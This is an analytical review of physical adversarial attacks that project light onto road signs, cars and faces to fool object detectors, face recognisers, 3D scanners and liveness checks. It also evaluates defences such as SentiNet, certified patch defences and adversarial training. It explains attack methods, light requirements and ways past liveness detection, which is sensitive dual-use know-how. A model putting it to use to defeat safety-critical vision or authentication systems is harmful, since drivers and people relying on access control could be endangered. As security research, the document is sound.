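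The attack's success rates against the detectors were still lower than the 97% to 100% measured indoors, where YOLOv3 had missed the sign in every frame at the same light level. Part of the drop could come from the reused patterns, the road scene behind the sign or the greater distance, but the test changed all three at once.

Lovisotto and colleagues found that ordinary headlights added too little light to matter. They expect high beams to weaken the attack but did not test them, reasoning that stop signs are mostly in towns, where drivers keep high beams off. They also filmed approaches at 190, 280 and 450 lux, but the rates above are only for the darkest condition.

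The projector in this test stood two metres in front of the stop sign, where a driver would see it, which is a serious practical limit. Stronger projectors could stand farther away. Lovisotto and colleagues calculate from manufacturers' figures that, at dusk with 120 lux of ambient light, one model could deliver 800 lux from 7.5 metres and a much more expensive one could do so from 13 metres. Neither distance comes from an experiment.

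### What full daylight implies

The brightest test in the lecture theatre was at 600 lux, one thirtieth of the 18,000 lux of a sunny day. Lovisotto and colleagues took no measurements near 18,000 lux, but the projector light needed there can be roughly estimated from the ratio of projector light to ambient light. The ratio was 2.7 in the brightest setting where the attack on YOLOv3 still worked almost every time. Matching that ratio on a sunny day would take about 48,000 lux from the projector, 60 times what it delivered.

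This extrapolation assumes that the camera adjusts its exposure and otherwise behaves as it did indoors. It also ignores the possibility that the network makes mistakes in bright light even without an attack, the one circumstance that might help an attacker. Even so, the gap is too wide for a better pattern to close.

Lovisotto and colleagues conclude that a daytime attack needs ambient light below about 400 lux, which means a dark overcast day or the time around sunrise and sunset. Their reference figures for sunrise and sunset are 400 lux under a clear sky and 40 lux under an overcast one. These figures are only a loose guide to the light on a particular sign. In their own road test, they recorded the 120-lux approach at about 5:40 p.m. on a clear day, some 40 minutes before sunset, when the reference figure would suggest well over 400 lux. The sign's face was presumably turned away from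 the sun or in shade. An assessor would therefore learn more from a light meter held against the sign than from the time of day or the weather report.

*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, a later study by Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), seems to contradict these findings. It describes its projected patterns as "robust to varying lighting conditions". The team attacked YOLOv3 by projecting patterns onto a toy car 33 cm long and measured how far the detector's confidence fell. They made 81 runs, one for each combination of three projectors, three light levels, three distances and three angles. The median fall was 12.7% at 100 lux, 10.6% at 200 lux and 8.9% at 400 lux, and the differences were not statistically significant ($p=0.33$).

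This is weak evidence of robustness. A median fall of about 10% means that most of the patterns hardly affected the detector, so brighter ambient light had little effect to undo. The range of light levels was also narrow. In the stop-sign study, the success rate against YOLOv3 fell only from 100% to 96.5% between 120 and 300 lux, and the steep decline came at 440 lux, just above the brightest level that Biton and colleagues tried. Their strongest projector, at 6,000 lumens, produced a median fall of 30%, compared with 7% for the weakest, at 1,800 lumens. That difference was not significant either ($p=0.09$), but its direction is what one would expect if the amount of light matters.

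Distance had by far the clearest effect in these runs. The median drop in confidence was under 1% with the camera half a metre from the car and 77% at 1.5 metres. Beyond 1.5 metres, YOLOv3 didn't detect the toy car even without a pattern, so the attack worked best at the edge of the detector's range.

### Curved surfaces and a model car

Vehicles are harder targets than signs because a pattern stretches and bends on a curved body, and the distortion changes with the viewpoint. In *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Yan and Liu (2024) tried to stop YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN from detecting a car. They describe scenarios in which an attacker projects onto a parked car, a traffic cone or a car in the next lane, but their experiment used a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car in a lecture room.

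To predict colours, they fitted the same kind of small network as Lovisotto and colleagues to photographs of the car under many projected colours. The addition is a model of the distortion, called a thin-plate spline. The name refers to a thin sheet of metal that somebody bends so that it passes through a set of fixed points. For a point $(x,y)$ in the projector's image, the spline predicts the horizontal position in the camera's picture as

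$$x'=a_0+a_1x+a_2y+\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,r_i^2\log r_i,$$

and a second equation of the same form gives the vertical position. Here $r_i$ is the distance from $(x,y)$ to the $i$-th control point, a point whose position is known in both pictures. Zhou and colleagues obtained these pairs by projecting a checkerboard onto the car and marking the corners of its squares by hand.

The first three terms can shift, stretch, rotate and shear the whole pattern. For a flat board seen from far away, they are enough, and all the weights $w_i$ are zero. On a car's rear, some squares of the checkerboard look wider than others, which no single stretch can reproduce. The weighted terms add these local bends, with the weights set so that every control point lands exactly on its position in the camera image. The mapping is smooth between these points.

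The spline relates two flat pictures and contains no model of the car's shape, unlike the Gaussian-splatting simulator used in later work. It therefore can't predict what a camera would see from a new angle, so Zhou and colleagues fitted a separate spline for each photographed angle and searched for a pattern that worked well on average across them. The spline also doesn't account for the weaker light on surfaces that face away from the projector. The rest of the search is the same as for the stop sign, except that it uses the confidence scores for "car".

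Zhou and colleagues report a success rate of up to 100%, reached against YOLOv3 at 100 lux, from 1.5 to 2 metres away and within 7.5° of straight ahead. Averaged over the test at 1.5 metres, the share of frames without a detected car was much lower.

| Ambient light | YOLOv3, pattern on | YOLOv3, no pattern | Mask R-CNN, pattern on | Mask R-CNN, no pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lux | 59% | 0% | 46% | 26% |
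| 200 lux | 31% | 0% | 36% | 30% |
| 500 lux | 23% | 0% | 18% | 25% |

For YOLOv3, the pattern clearly caused the misses, and their number fell as the room got brighter. At angles between 7.5° and 20° on one side, the camera captured less of the lit area and the attack usually worked less well.

Mask R-CNN's miss rates overstate the effect of the attack, because it missed the model car in a quarter or more of frames with no pattern. The pattern raised the miss rate by 20 percentage points at 100 lux and only 6 at 200 lux. At 500 lux, Mask R-CNN found the car more often with the pattern than without it. Zhou and colleagues again attribute its resilience to more robust features and the region-proposal stage, but the high error rate without an attack also shows that a model car is a poor stand-in for a real one.

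A full-size car would need a hundred times as much light as the model, a scaling problem that also applies to the miniature locker in the depth-estimation attack. Zhou and colleagues equate their distances of 1.5 to 2.5 metres with 15 to 25 metres on a road. This is correct for the car's apparent size, but an ordinary 3,000-lumen projector would not light a real car equally well at those road distances. They also state that the attack works only on objects that are stationary or moving slowly relative to the projector, which makes their scenario with two cars on a motorway-like road the least convincing of the three.

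### A parked car outdoors

Biton and colleagues tested a full-size car, using a projector and camera on university grounds to attack the detector YOLOv4. Like Kusakabe and colleagues, they optimised each pattern on the real object. The detector's confidence in the parked car fell from 0.95 to 0, so it no longer detected the car. For a stop sign, the confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.39.

These are single confidence scores from the last step of each search, not success rates. At a score of 0.39, a detector with the threshold of 0.4 that Lovisotto and colleagues used for YOLOv3 would have narrowly missed the sign, but one with a threshold of 0.3 would still have reported it. Outdoors, the scores rose and fell from one step to the next because the scene changed between photographs, so another photograph of the final pattern could have given a different score. Biton and colleagues don't state how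 bright it was, so the tests can't show how much daylight a pattern on a car can withstand.

The colour of the car probably also matters. In an indoor test with six ceramic cups that differed only in colour, projected patterns reduced the detector's confidence by 100% for the white, light grey and yellow cups, but by only 78% for the green cup, 46% for the orange and 45% for the blue. This agrees with the optical argument about feasible sets and suggests a dark blue car would be harder to hide than a white one.

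Biton and colleagues rule out moving targets because the projector can't adjust the pattern fast enough. They also rule out objects that have no continuous surface, such as bicycles. In traffic, this leaves road signs and parked vehicles.

### From a missed frame to a missed stop

Nearly all the detectors and classifiers in these experiments date from before 2021. The main exception is YOLOv11, on which Biton and colleagues tested patterns made for two older detectors. Its confidence in a small stop sign indoors fell by 31% and 33%, and it no longer detected a cup. It didn't detect the toy car even without a projection. A newer detector therefore isn't necessarily immune, but tests on a few objects at close range are weak evidence of how current driving systems would perform.

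Even if an attack succeeds on every individual frame, that doesn't establish that a car would fail to stop. A car travelling at 50 km/h would cover the 11 metres of the road test in 0.8 seconds. In that time, YOLOv3 would process about 36 frames at 22 milliseconds each, while Mask R-CNN would process two or three at 300 milliseconds each. If each frame independently had a 77% chance of a miss, YOLOv3 would miss the sign in every frame in about one approach in ten thousand, and Mask R-CNN would do so in roughly half of them.

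Neither number is a forecast, because misses aren't independent and tend to cluster at certain distances. A detector that misses 77% of frames might detect the sign reliably for the last quarter of the approach, or intermittently throughout. But the example shows that the same frame-level rate can have very different consequences for the vehicle. The outcome also depends on how the software combines frames. A system that acts on a single detection is hard to attack, but requiring several detections in a row to avoid false alarms makes the attacker's task easier.

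The distance at which the system first recognises the sign matters more than the average rate. Robohub's article on printed attacks describes signs that detectors found only from about a metre away, which according to the article is too late for a vehicle to react. The recording of the dusk test ends at 7 metres from the sign. With firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car at 15 km/h stops in about 1.5 metres, so it could have recognised the sign after the recording ended and still have stopped in time. At 50 km/h it would need 16 metres, so first recognising the sign at 7 metres would be too late.

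The success rates for the sign classifiers come from tests in which a person had already located the sign. In a driving system, a detector has to do that, and if it succeeds, the system has still registered a sign even when the label is wrong. The car's response then depends on which wrong label it gets, since "give way" leads to different behaviour from a speed limit, but the success rates count all wrong labels alike. Many vehicles also have a map, other sensors or a human driver, any of which may reveal the junction.

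Tests on products come closer to answering the question, but those described here caused false detections, not missed signs. *Spoofing Mobileye 630’s Video Camera Using a Projector* (2021) reports that a projector caused the Mobileye 630 PRO, a driver-assistance system sold for use in ordinary cars, to issue false notifications about road signs. The Tesla that braked for a projected pedestrian made the same kind of error. A false detection requires one convincing image, whereas hiding a real stop sign requires a pattern that keeps working through the whole approach, on a network whose parameters the attacker probably doesn't have.

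## Projection onto faces

Daylight and distance limit projector attacks on road signs. Face recognition at a door or a desk takes place in a much darker room, with the person close to the camera, so even a small projector can be bright enough to show up against the ambient light. But a face is harder to project onto than a sign.

### A score and a threshold

*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) divides face verification into steps. A detector finds the face, and an alignment step rotates and scales it to put the eyes, nose and mouth in standard positions. A neural network converts the aligned face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a matcher compares this with a stored embedding. Alignment alone raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an open-source recogniser, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removed about two thirds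 of its errors. A pattern that disrupts detection or alignment can therefore cause a wrong result before the matcher compares the embeddings.

A common similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

$$s(a,b)=\frac{e(a)\cdot e(b)}{\|e(a)\|\,\|e(b)\|}.$$

Here $e(a)$ is the embedding of picture $a$. The system matches two pictures to the same person if $s$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. If $a$ is a picture of the attacker taken under the projection, impersonation requires $s(a,t)\ge\tau$, where $t$ is the target's stored picture. Obfuscation requires $s(a,a_0)<\tau$, where $a_0$ is the attacker's own stored picture.

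Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 0.5, and that without a projection the attacker scores 0.8 against their own picture and 0.1 against the target's. Obfuscation then has to lower the first score by a little over 0.3, and moving the embedding in almost any direction helps. Impersonation has to raise the second score by 0.4, which requires moving the embedding towards one particular point.

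Operators usually choose the threshold by its false accept rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. A rate of 0.01%, or one in 10,000, may be strict enough for verification, which compares a face with one stored picture. Identification compares a face with many. With 10,000 stored people, the chance of at least one false match at that rate would be about 63% if the comparisons were independent. A stricter threshold reduces false matches and makes impersonation harder, but it makes obfuscation easier. Attack success rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the threshold.

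### Skin as a projection surface

A face curves away from the projector at the cheeks and the sides of the nose, so the light is weaker there, and the nose can block the pattern from reaching part of the face. Skin is also translucent, so some of the light enters it, scatters and comes out a short distance away, which blurs the pattern's fine detail and changes its colour.

Movement causes a different problem. In the stop-sign tests, the camera moved but the pattern stayed fixed on the sign. A projector aimed at a face stays still when the person turns or leans forward, so the pattern slides across the skin, and light computed for an eyebrow may land on the forehead. Facial expressions also change the shape of the surface.

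### The 2020 feasibility study

In *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, researchers at Visa and Michigan State University tested 50 people in a room with fixed lighting. They computed each projected pattern from a picture of the attacker and one or more photographs of the target. The recognition system's stored picture was a different photograph of the target.

The study's main technical idea is a shortcut for handling movement. Instead of averaging the losses over many altered pictures, as expectation over transformation does, the researchers averaged the pictures first:

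$$\bar a=w_0\,a+\sum_i w_i\,T_i(a).$$

Each $T_i$ shifts, turns or resizes the face, and the weights add up to 1. At each step the network processes only $\bar a$ and the original $a$, which is fast enough to compute a pattern while the person waits. However, the average of a face and a shifted copy looks like a double exposure, and the network's output for it is not the average of its outputs for the two faces. The researchers acknowledge this trade-off and report that the shortcut preserved similarity to the target under shifts and rotations better than no protection against movement did. They don't compare the shortcut with the full method.

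Their colour correction is cruder. They projected test colours onto a white background, photographed them and fitted a function to undo the change, so the correction doesn't account for the properties of skin. The derivation also requires the projector to produce negative changes in colour, which is impossible because a projector can only add light. This correction did much worse than OPAD's on the book, but its success on faces suggests that patterns with quite inaccurate colours could fool the recognisers.

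| Task | FaceNet (white-box) | SphereFace (white-box) | Commercial system (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonate one fixed celebrity | 23 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Impersonate one of three celebrities | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 | Not tested |
| Impersonate people who look similar | 44 of 50 | 39 of 50 | Not tested |
| Obfuscation | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The impersonation results are unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers set the threshold at a false accept rate of 0.01%, filmed each attempt for about 30 seconds, and counted it as a success if any one picture reached the threshold. With ten independent pictures per second, about 3% of attempts would succeed by chance, and the real figure is probably lower because neighbouring video frames are so alike. But one match in 30 seconds doesn't make the disguise reliable. It would open a door whose lock keeps checking pictures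 until one matches, though perhaps not one that requires several matches in a row.

The obfuscation results are weaker evidence than the impersonation results. The paper states the success rule only for impersonation. If the researchers reversed it for obfuscation, a single picture below the threshold would count as a success, and a turned head alone might produce one. They also report no test with plain projector light, which is unlikely to make someone match a chosen celebrity but could well stop a person from matching their own picture.

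The result on the commercial system matters most for real deployments, because the researchers attacked it with patterns computed on FaceNet. The attack succeeded in 15 of 25 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 39% to 79%. All 25 attempts targeted the actor Rowan Atkinson, and some faces may be easier to match than others. In one successful attempt, the projected light appears to have misled the system's face detector, but the system still accepted the match, so it isn't clear which part of the picture it compared.

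Attempts failed when the light covered so much of the face that the detector no longer found it, when strong room light overpowered the pattern, when the head was at an extreme angle, or when the projection was out of focus. The first of these is a failure only for impersonation, since going undetected would help someone trying to evade a surveillance camera. The researchers say they did not systematically test other thresholds or environments, and they call for tests of lighting, head position and repeatability.

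In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) criticise the 2020 method for requiring access to the target person and to the model. This overstates its requirements, since photographs of the target were enough and the attacker did not know the commercial system's parameters. The attacker did need to know the environment in advance, because the colour correction depends on the room's light.

FaceNet and SphereFace are old. Later recognisers such as ArcFace use training methods that separate identities more clearly, and Fitzsimmons and Czajka expect this to make attacks harder. The 2020 rates should not be applied to these later recognisers without new tests.

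### ProjAttacker's texture and its model of skin

Liu and colleagues' ProjAttacker replaces the flat pattern with a three-dimensional texture and calculates how light reflects from skin instead of calibrating on a white background.

According to *Face De-Identification*, the method starts from a 3D morphable model so that the pattern fits the shape of the face. Such a model is a statistical description of faces built from many scans. It represents any face's colouring as an average plus a weighted sum of typical variations,

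$$T=\bar T+\sum_i\beta_i\,T_i,$$

and does the same for shape. Because the texture belongs to a curved surface, the computer can draw it as it would look on a turned head, which is difficult with a flat pattern.

Liu, Wei and colleagues show in *Supplementary Material for ProjAttacker* that the resulting pattern contains eyebrows, eyes and a nose, so it looks more like a second face laid over the attacker's own than like the abstract patterns used on objects. Part of its effect may come simply from showing the recogniser someone else's features, which would make ProjAttacker partly a projected disguise as well as an adversarial example. To allow for movement, the researchers shifted and rotated the pattern at random during the search. They report negligible misalignment in 50 physical tests, but the supplement doesn't state how far out of place the patterns were.

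The "light reflection function" predicts the colour of lit skin from complete spectra. Its ingredients are the projector's spectrum $S_P$, the spectrum of natural light $S_N$, the skin's reflectance $\rho$ and three standard functions $\sigma_k$ that describe human colour vision. In the usual notation of colour science, they combine as

$$X_k=\int\big(S_P(\lambda)+S_N(\lambda)\big)\,\rho(\lambda)\,\sigma_k(\lambda)\,d\lambda,\qquad k=1,2,3,$$

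where $\lambda$ is the wavelength. A standard conversion turns the three values $X_k$ into red, green and blue.

Two lights can look the same on white paper but different on skin. A projector makes yellow by mixing red and green, whereas a yellow-filtered lamp may emit mostly wavelengths in between. Skin reflects these wavelengths by different amounts, so the two yellows no longer match. Predicting this difference requires the spectrum of each light, not just three colour values.

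The function uses a single reflectance curve for "Asian skin", but real faces also have lips, eyebrows and facial hair, and skin colour varies between people. It treats natural light as sunlight, which poorly describes a corridor with LED lamps, and $\sigma_k$ describes a human eye rather than a camera's sensor. According to the abstract, the function accounts for reflection and diffraction, but the components in the supplement only determine how much light each point sends back, so they omit the blurring caused by translucency. OPAD's measured colour matrix would at least capture the actual person's skin colour, but the person would have to keep still during the measurement.

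### Imitating the camera's software

Before storing an image, a camera's software adjusts contrast, colour and tone and removes noise, which can weaken a pattern or change its colours. Ordinary camera software also isn't differentiable, which makes it harder for an attacker to use gradients.

Liu and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate camera software. It takes a picture and six settings (contrast, saturation, tone curve, colour correction and two kinds of noise removal) and returns the processed picture. They trained it on 2,270 pairs of pictures from an open-source simulator of such software. The network is differentiable, so the search for a pattern can use gradients. Varying the six settings can make the pattern less dependent on one camera.

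The network can only be as accurate as the simulator that supplied its examples. The training pictures came from a general collection of everyday scenes, while phone makers use their own processing, often with separate steps for faces. The six settings also leave out automatic exposure, which greatly reduced the projector's range of colours in the stop-sign tests. Automatic exposure could matter more than noise removal when a bright pattern is projected onto a dim face.

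Liu and colleagues conclude from digital and physical tests that ProjAttacker is effective. They argue that it can switch between targets quickly and is better suited to passing liveness detection than masks are.

### What liveness detection looks for

Liveness detection, also called presentation attack detection, checks whether the camera is viewing a living person rather than a photograph, screen or mask. Fitzsimmons and Czajka list cues that such systems use, including unnatural texture, fine noise, blinking and movement on request. Some systems also measure depth.

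A person with a pattern projected onto their face still blinks, turns their head when asked and has a three-dimensional face. A check based on these cues can correctly detect a living person while the recogniser misidentifies them. The 2020 researchers suspected that defences designed for printed photographs and masks would be inadequate against projection, but they had not tested this.

Projected eyebrows and a projected nose change the colour and fine structure of the skin, and the edges of the pattern may not follow the real features exactly. A liveness detector that checks texture could learn to recognise these signs, although one trained only on prints and screens might miss them. The argument that a living face passes liveness detection therefore applies mainly to checks of motion and depth.

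Liu and colleagues say that masks often fail liveness checks because they cover the face. A projector may therefore have an advantage over a mask, but masks don't always fail. In *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) found vulnerabilities when they tested printed three-dimensional face textures on commercial products, including four anti-spoofing services, two phones and two access control systems.

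The *Ghost Attack* experiments use a pane of glass to reflect a face from a screen into the camera, so the light never touches the attacker. Fitzsimmons and Czajka report that the attack got past face matchers and liveness checks at the same time, but the "attacker" in their tests was a picture on a laptop screen. The supposedly genuine faces were apparently also pictures on the laptop, yet without any reflection, the liveness models classified less than 6.67% of them as fake.

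This low error rate suggests a problem with the liveness models, because they are supposed to reject a face on a screen. Fitzsimmons and Czajka had trained two of the three models on collections that include faces replayed on screens, yet they take the rate as a sign that living subjects would have given the same results. A test using models that already accept a face on a laptop as a living person can't show whether the reflection makes a living person harder to verify.

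### Thirty people compare three attacks

In the ProjAttacker user study, Liu and colleagues compared their method with the printed face textures of Yang and colleagues and with TAP, an adversarial patch for faces. They explained physical adversarial attacks to 30 participants and showed them pictures of the three methods. Each participant then chose the best method for stealthiness, for practicability and for aesthetics.

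These votes contribute to hiPAA, a scoring system that also covers effectiveness, robustness and cost. The votes rank the methods in those pictures but don't show whether any of them would escape notice, because a participant who found all three obvious still had to choose the least obvious one. The options included no picture of a bare face, and the participants already knew they were looking at attacks. They also judged photographs, which may leave out the projector and its beam.

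Another weakness of the practicability votes is that practicality depends on preparation time, equipment and how often the attack fails, which people can't judge from a picture. Participants who had just learned about the subject probably relied heavily on the researchers' explanation.

With 30 votes for each quality, small leads would also mean little. If people chose at random among the three methods, each would still receive 15 or more votes about 4% of the time.

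### A portable projector and camera

In January 2025, a separate study addressed a smaller practical problem, the loss of detail and colour in portable projectors and cameras. The researchers built these devices' limited resolution and colour changes into the digital attack, so that the search would not rely on detail the devices couldn't reproduce. On average, similarity scores were only 14% lower in the physical attack than in the digital one. The researchers report high success rates in white-box and black-box tests, including against commercial recognisers. They tested real attackers and "spoof" attackers, a term that usually means a photograph or mask in place of a living face.

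Whether a 14% loss in score makes an attack fail depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an attack that scores 0.70 digitally would score about 0.60 physically and still pass, but one that scores 0.55 digitally would fall to about 0.47 and fail. The 14% is also an average, so it doesn't show how much the loss varies between people, and a few large losses matter more to an attacker than many small ones. The result is still useful because it separates the loss caused by the devices from the question of whether the pattern fools the recogniser at all.

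### Corrupting the shape instead of the colour

Some recognisers use the shape of the face instead of an ordinary picture. A structured-light scanner measures this shape by projecting stripes onto the face and photographing how they bend. Once the scanner has identified which projector column lit a given camera pixel, it can calculate the distance to the corresponding point on the face from the geometry of the projector and the camera.

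To identify the column, many scanners project the same wave of light and dark stripes $N$ times, shifting it slightly each time. One camera pixel then records the brightnesses

$$I_n=A+B\cos\!\left(\varphi-\frac{2\pi n}{N}\right),\qquad n=0,\dots,N-1.$$

Here $A$ is the average brightness, $B$ is the strength of the stripes, and the phase $\varphi$ gives the pixel's position within a stripe. The scanner recovers it from

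$$\varphi=\arctan\frac{\sum_n I_n\sin(2\pi n/N)}{\sum_n I_n\cos(2\pi n/N)}.$$

Another set of patterns identifies the stripe. An error in $\varphi$ gives the scanner the wrong projector column, so the point appears too near or too far away.

In *Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) calculated which depth errors would make a shape recogniser identify the wrong person, then worked backwards to the projected stripes that would cause them. The stripes distort the face shape that the recogniser receives.

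Li and colleagues describe two versions of the attack. The first slightly shifts the stripes that the scanner projects, which requires control of the scanner's own projector, and they acknowledge that an attacker usually doesn't have this. The second uses an additional projector to lay a pattern over the stripes. They aimed it at scanners that need only one photograph and estimate the phase with a neural network.

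The formula shows why a steady extra pattern is better suited to attacking a scanner that takes only one photograph. With four shifts, $A=100$, $B=50$ and $\varphi=60°$, the brightnesses are 125, 143.3, 75 and 56.7, and the formula gives $\arctan(86.6/50)=60°$. If a second projector adds 30 to all four, both sums stay the same and the result is still 60°. Extra light that doesn't change between the photographs cancels out unless it saturates the camera. A scanner that takes one photograph can't cancel the light this way, so the light can distort its measurement.

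Li and colleagues say that earlier optical attacks ignored the translucency of skin, but their simulator also treats skin as opaque. It multiplies the skin's reflectance at each point by the light arriving there, which depends on the direction the surface faces. This accounts for curvature and differences in skin colour. For movement, they rotate and shift the simulated face at random during the search, a three-dimensional form of expectation over transformation.

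The table gives the digital results for five recognisers that process faces as point clouds. The last column shows the highest targeted success rate among four older attacks.

| Shape recogniser | Any wrong person | Chosen person | Chosen person, best older attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 95% | 62% | 58% |
| PointNet++ (SSG) | 93% | 37% | 45% |
| PointNet++ (MSG) | 99% | 26% | 38% |
| DGCNN | 96% | 55% | 43% |
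| CurveNet | 97% | 57% | 53% |

Li and colleagues write that their targeted attack outperformed all but one of the older methods. On both versions of PointNet++, however, three of the four older methods did better. The new attack's more consistent advantage is that it distorted the face less. In the targeted tests, its average shape error was the smallest for every recogniser and often less than half that of the oldest method.

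Patterns computed for one shape recogniser transferred poorly to the others. Untargeted attacks succeeded in 32% of cases on average across the 20 pairs of different recognisers, compared with 18% for the oldest method. An attacker who doesn't know the recogniser should therefore expect a success rate far below the 93% to 99% in the table.

For the physical tests, the researchers built their own scanner from an industrial camera and home projectors. In tests on ten people, each of the two versions of the attack made the system mistake nine (90%) for someone else and four (40%) for a chosen target. Ten people are too few to show whether one version works better, and four successes would also be compatible with a true targeted rate of 15% or 70%.

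These recognisers also had no threshold for rejecting an unfamiliar face. Li and colleagues had trained them to choose among the people in a data set, so they always identified a distorted face as one of those people. A phone that compares a face with its owner's can reject one that does not match. The untargeted result suggests that altered light could lock the owner out, but it provides little evidence about whether it could let a stranger in. Li and colleagues expect the attack to extend to infrared scanners, which they did not test.

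In *DepthFake*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues projected structured light onto a printed photograph so that a depth camera would measure the shape of a face on flat paper. In tests with 50 users, the attack succeeded in 79.4% of attempts against the depth check alone and in 59.4% when the system checked depth and colour together. Passing a depth check that relies on projected light therefore does not prove that a face is live, although liveness detection uses depth as one of its cues for rejecting photographs.

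## Defences and what they assume

A depth check assumes that a flat photograph can't produce the depth readings of a face, but projected stripes can make it do so. Researchers designed most other defences for edited image files or printed patches, so they may not work against light that covers a whole object.

### Looking for one small region

SentiNet, a detector of physical attacks that Chou and colleagues published in 2018, assumes that a small part of the picture causes the error. A sticker on a stop sign usually works this way, because the classifier responds to the sticker and largely ignores the rest of the sign. SentiNet looks for such a region in four steps:

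1. It computes a saliency map, which marks the pixels that contributed most to the classifier's label, and cuts out the region they form.
2. It pastes this region onto other pictures and counts how often the classifier now gives them the suspect label.
3. It pastes a region of the same shape, filled with noise or a checkerboard, onto the same pictures and records the classifier's confidence. This measures how much the region disturbs the classifier just by covering things up.
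4. It compares the two results with the range for unaltered pictures and flags anything outside it.

A printed patch stands out because it changes the labels the classifier gives to many pictures, while a meaningless patch of the same size has little effect. The defender sets the acceptable range using only unaltered pictures, so no examples of attacks are needed.

When a projected pattern covers a whole sign, the salient region is most of the sign, and pasting it onto another picture hides most of that picture. The label changes, but noise of the same size would also have confused the classifier. An unaltered stop sign behaves in much the same way, since its face hides most of any picture it is pasted onto and changes the label to "stop". The projected pattern therefore falls within the normal range.

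Lovisotto and colleagues tested SentiNet against the projection attack on their two sign classifiers, and 93% to 100% of frames escaped detection, depending on the network, the light level and the filling. The figures for bright light mean little because the projection fooled Gtsrb-CNN in only about an eighth of frames at 600 lux, so most frames probably contained no error for SentiNet to find. The results at 120 and 180 lux are better evidence because the attack nearly always worked at those levels. On the same network, 93% to 95% of those frames still escaped detection. The researchers had also replaced SentiNet's original method of computing saliency maps, which marked regions too coarsely.

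The projected pattern evades the defence because of its size, not because it is made of light. A printed poster covering the whole sign would probably evade it too, while a projector that lit only a small spot would lose this advantage.

### Guarantees for patches of limited size

Certified patch defences also rely on locality, but they guarantee mathematically that no patch up to a certain size can change the label of a given picture, whatever the patch looks like.

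One common design never shows the classifier the whole picture. It cuts the picture into overlapping vertical bands $s$ pixels wide, one starting at each column and wrapping round at the edge. The classifier labels each band separately, and the label with the most votes wins. A patch $m$ pixels wide touches at most $m+s-1$ bands. At worst, it moves all of those votes from the correct label to one wrong label, which reduces the correct label's lead by twice that number. The correct label is therefore certain to win if its lead is greater than

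$$2(m+s-1).$$

Suppose the picture is 32 pixels wide, like the input to Gtsrb-CNN, and the bands are 4 pixels wide. A patch 5 pixels wide touches 8 bands, so a lead of more than 16 votes guarantees the label. If 26 bands vote for "stop" and 6 for something else, the lead is 20 and the guarantee holds. A projection covering a sign 25 pixels wide touches 28 bands, so the guarantee requires a lead of more than 56 votes, but there are only 32 votes in total. With these settings, even a unanimous vote can't guarantee the label against a change more than 12 pixels wide.

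Light can also break the guarantee's second condition, that everything outside the patch stays the same. Some of the projection may land on the pole or the background, and a camera with automatic exposure may darken the whole frame if the pattern is bright. Every band then changes a little, so counting the affected bands no longer supports the guarantee.

An object detector processes the whole street scene, in which the sign may be small enough to fall within a certified defence's limit on patch size. But the guarantee would then have to hold for any content in the area of the sign, including a perfect picture of the background, and no detector can be guaranteed to find a sign under that condition. A certified defence might still give the right label under a projector attack, but without the guarantee that is its main advantage.

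### Adversarial training and random resizing

Adversarial training adds altered pictures with correct labels to a network's training. Lovisotto and colleagues made theirs with the fast gradient sign method,

$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big),$$

where $L$ is the network's error on picture $x$ with correct label $y$. The method moves every pixel value by the same amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction increases the error. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.2, which is a fifth of the full range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. This defence assumes that an attack makes a limited change to each pixel, but the change can be anywhere. That suits a pattern spread over a sign better than SentiNet's assumption does.

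Another defence tested was random resizing, which enlarges each picture by a random amount and pads it before classification. It assumes that a pattern works only at one exact size and position. The table gives the attack success rate with each defence and, in brackets, the change in percentage points from the undefended network.

| Ambient light | Gtsrb-CNN, adversarial training | Gtsrb-CNN, random resizing | Lisa-CNN, adversarial training | Lisa-CNN, random resizing |
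|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 20.23% (−79.7) | 99.55% (−0.4) | 0.06% (−99.9) | 100.00% (0.0) |
| 180 lux | 23.57% (−67.0) | 90.02% (−0.5) | 0.88% (−99.1) | 99.90% (−0.1) |
| 300 lux | 48.18% (−8.3) | 86.78% (+30.3) | 0.00% (−99.8) | 99.98% (+0.2) |
| 440 lux | 40.24% (−16.1) | 82.96% (+26.6) | 0.59% (−97.9) | 99.95% (+1.5) |
| 600 lux | 10.91% (−1.9) | 51.37% (+38.6) | 0.04% (−69.0) | 95.71% (+26.7) |

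At 120 lux, adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate from 99.96% to 20.23% on Gtsrb-CNN and from 100% to 0.06% on Lisa-CNN. Accuracy on unaltered signs fell slightly, from 98.47% to 98.08% on Gtsrb-CNN and from 95.90% to 95.55% on Lisa-CNN, though for Gtsrb-CNN this still means about a quarter more errors on those signs.

These results are much weaker evidence for the defence than they look because, as Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge, only the defender adapted in this test. They computed every pattern for the original networks, then showed the same videos to the hardened ones. A white-box attacker would compute a new pattern for the hardened network, and nobody knows how often that would succeed.

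Lovisotto and colleagues rewrote both networks and trained them from scratch, so the hardened versions differed from the originals in more than the adversarial examples used in training. Some of the improvement in the table may therefore come from replacing the network that the attacker had studied.

Random resizing failed because the attack had already used expectation over transformation to optimise its patterns for many sizes and angles. Resizing also made the networks less accurate, which Lovisotto and colleagues attribute to too little variety in the networks' original training. The attack's success rate counts every frame without a recognised stop sign, so resizing itself probably caused many of the extra "successes" in bright light.

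### Two newer defences for road signs

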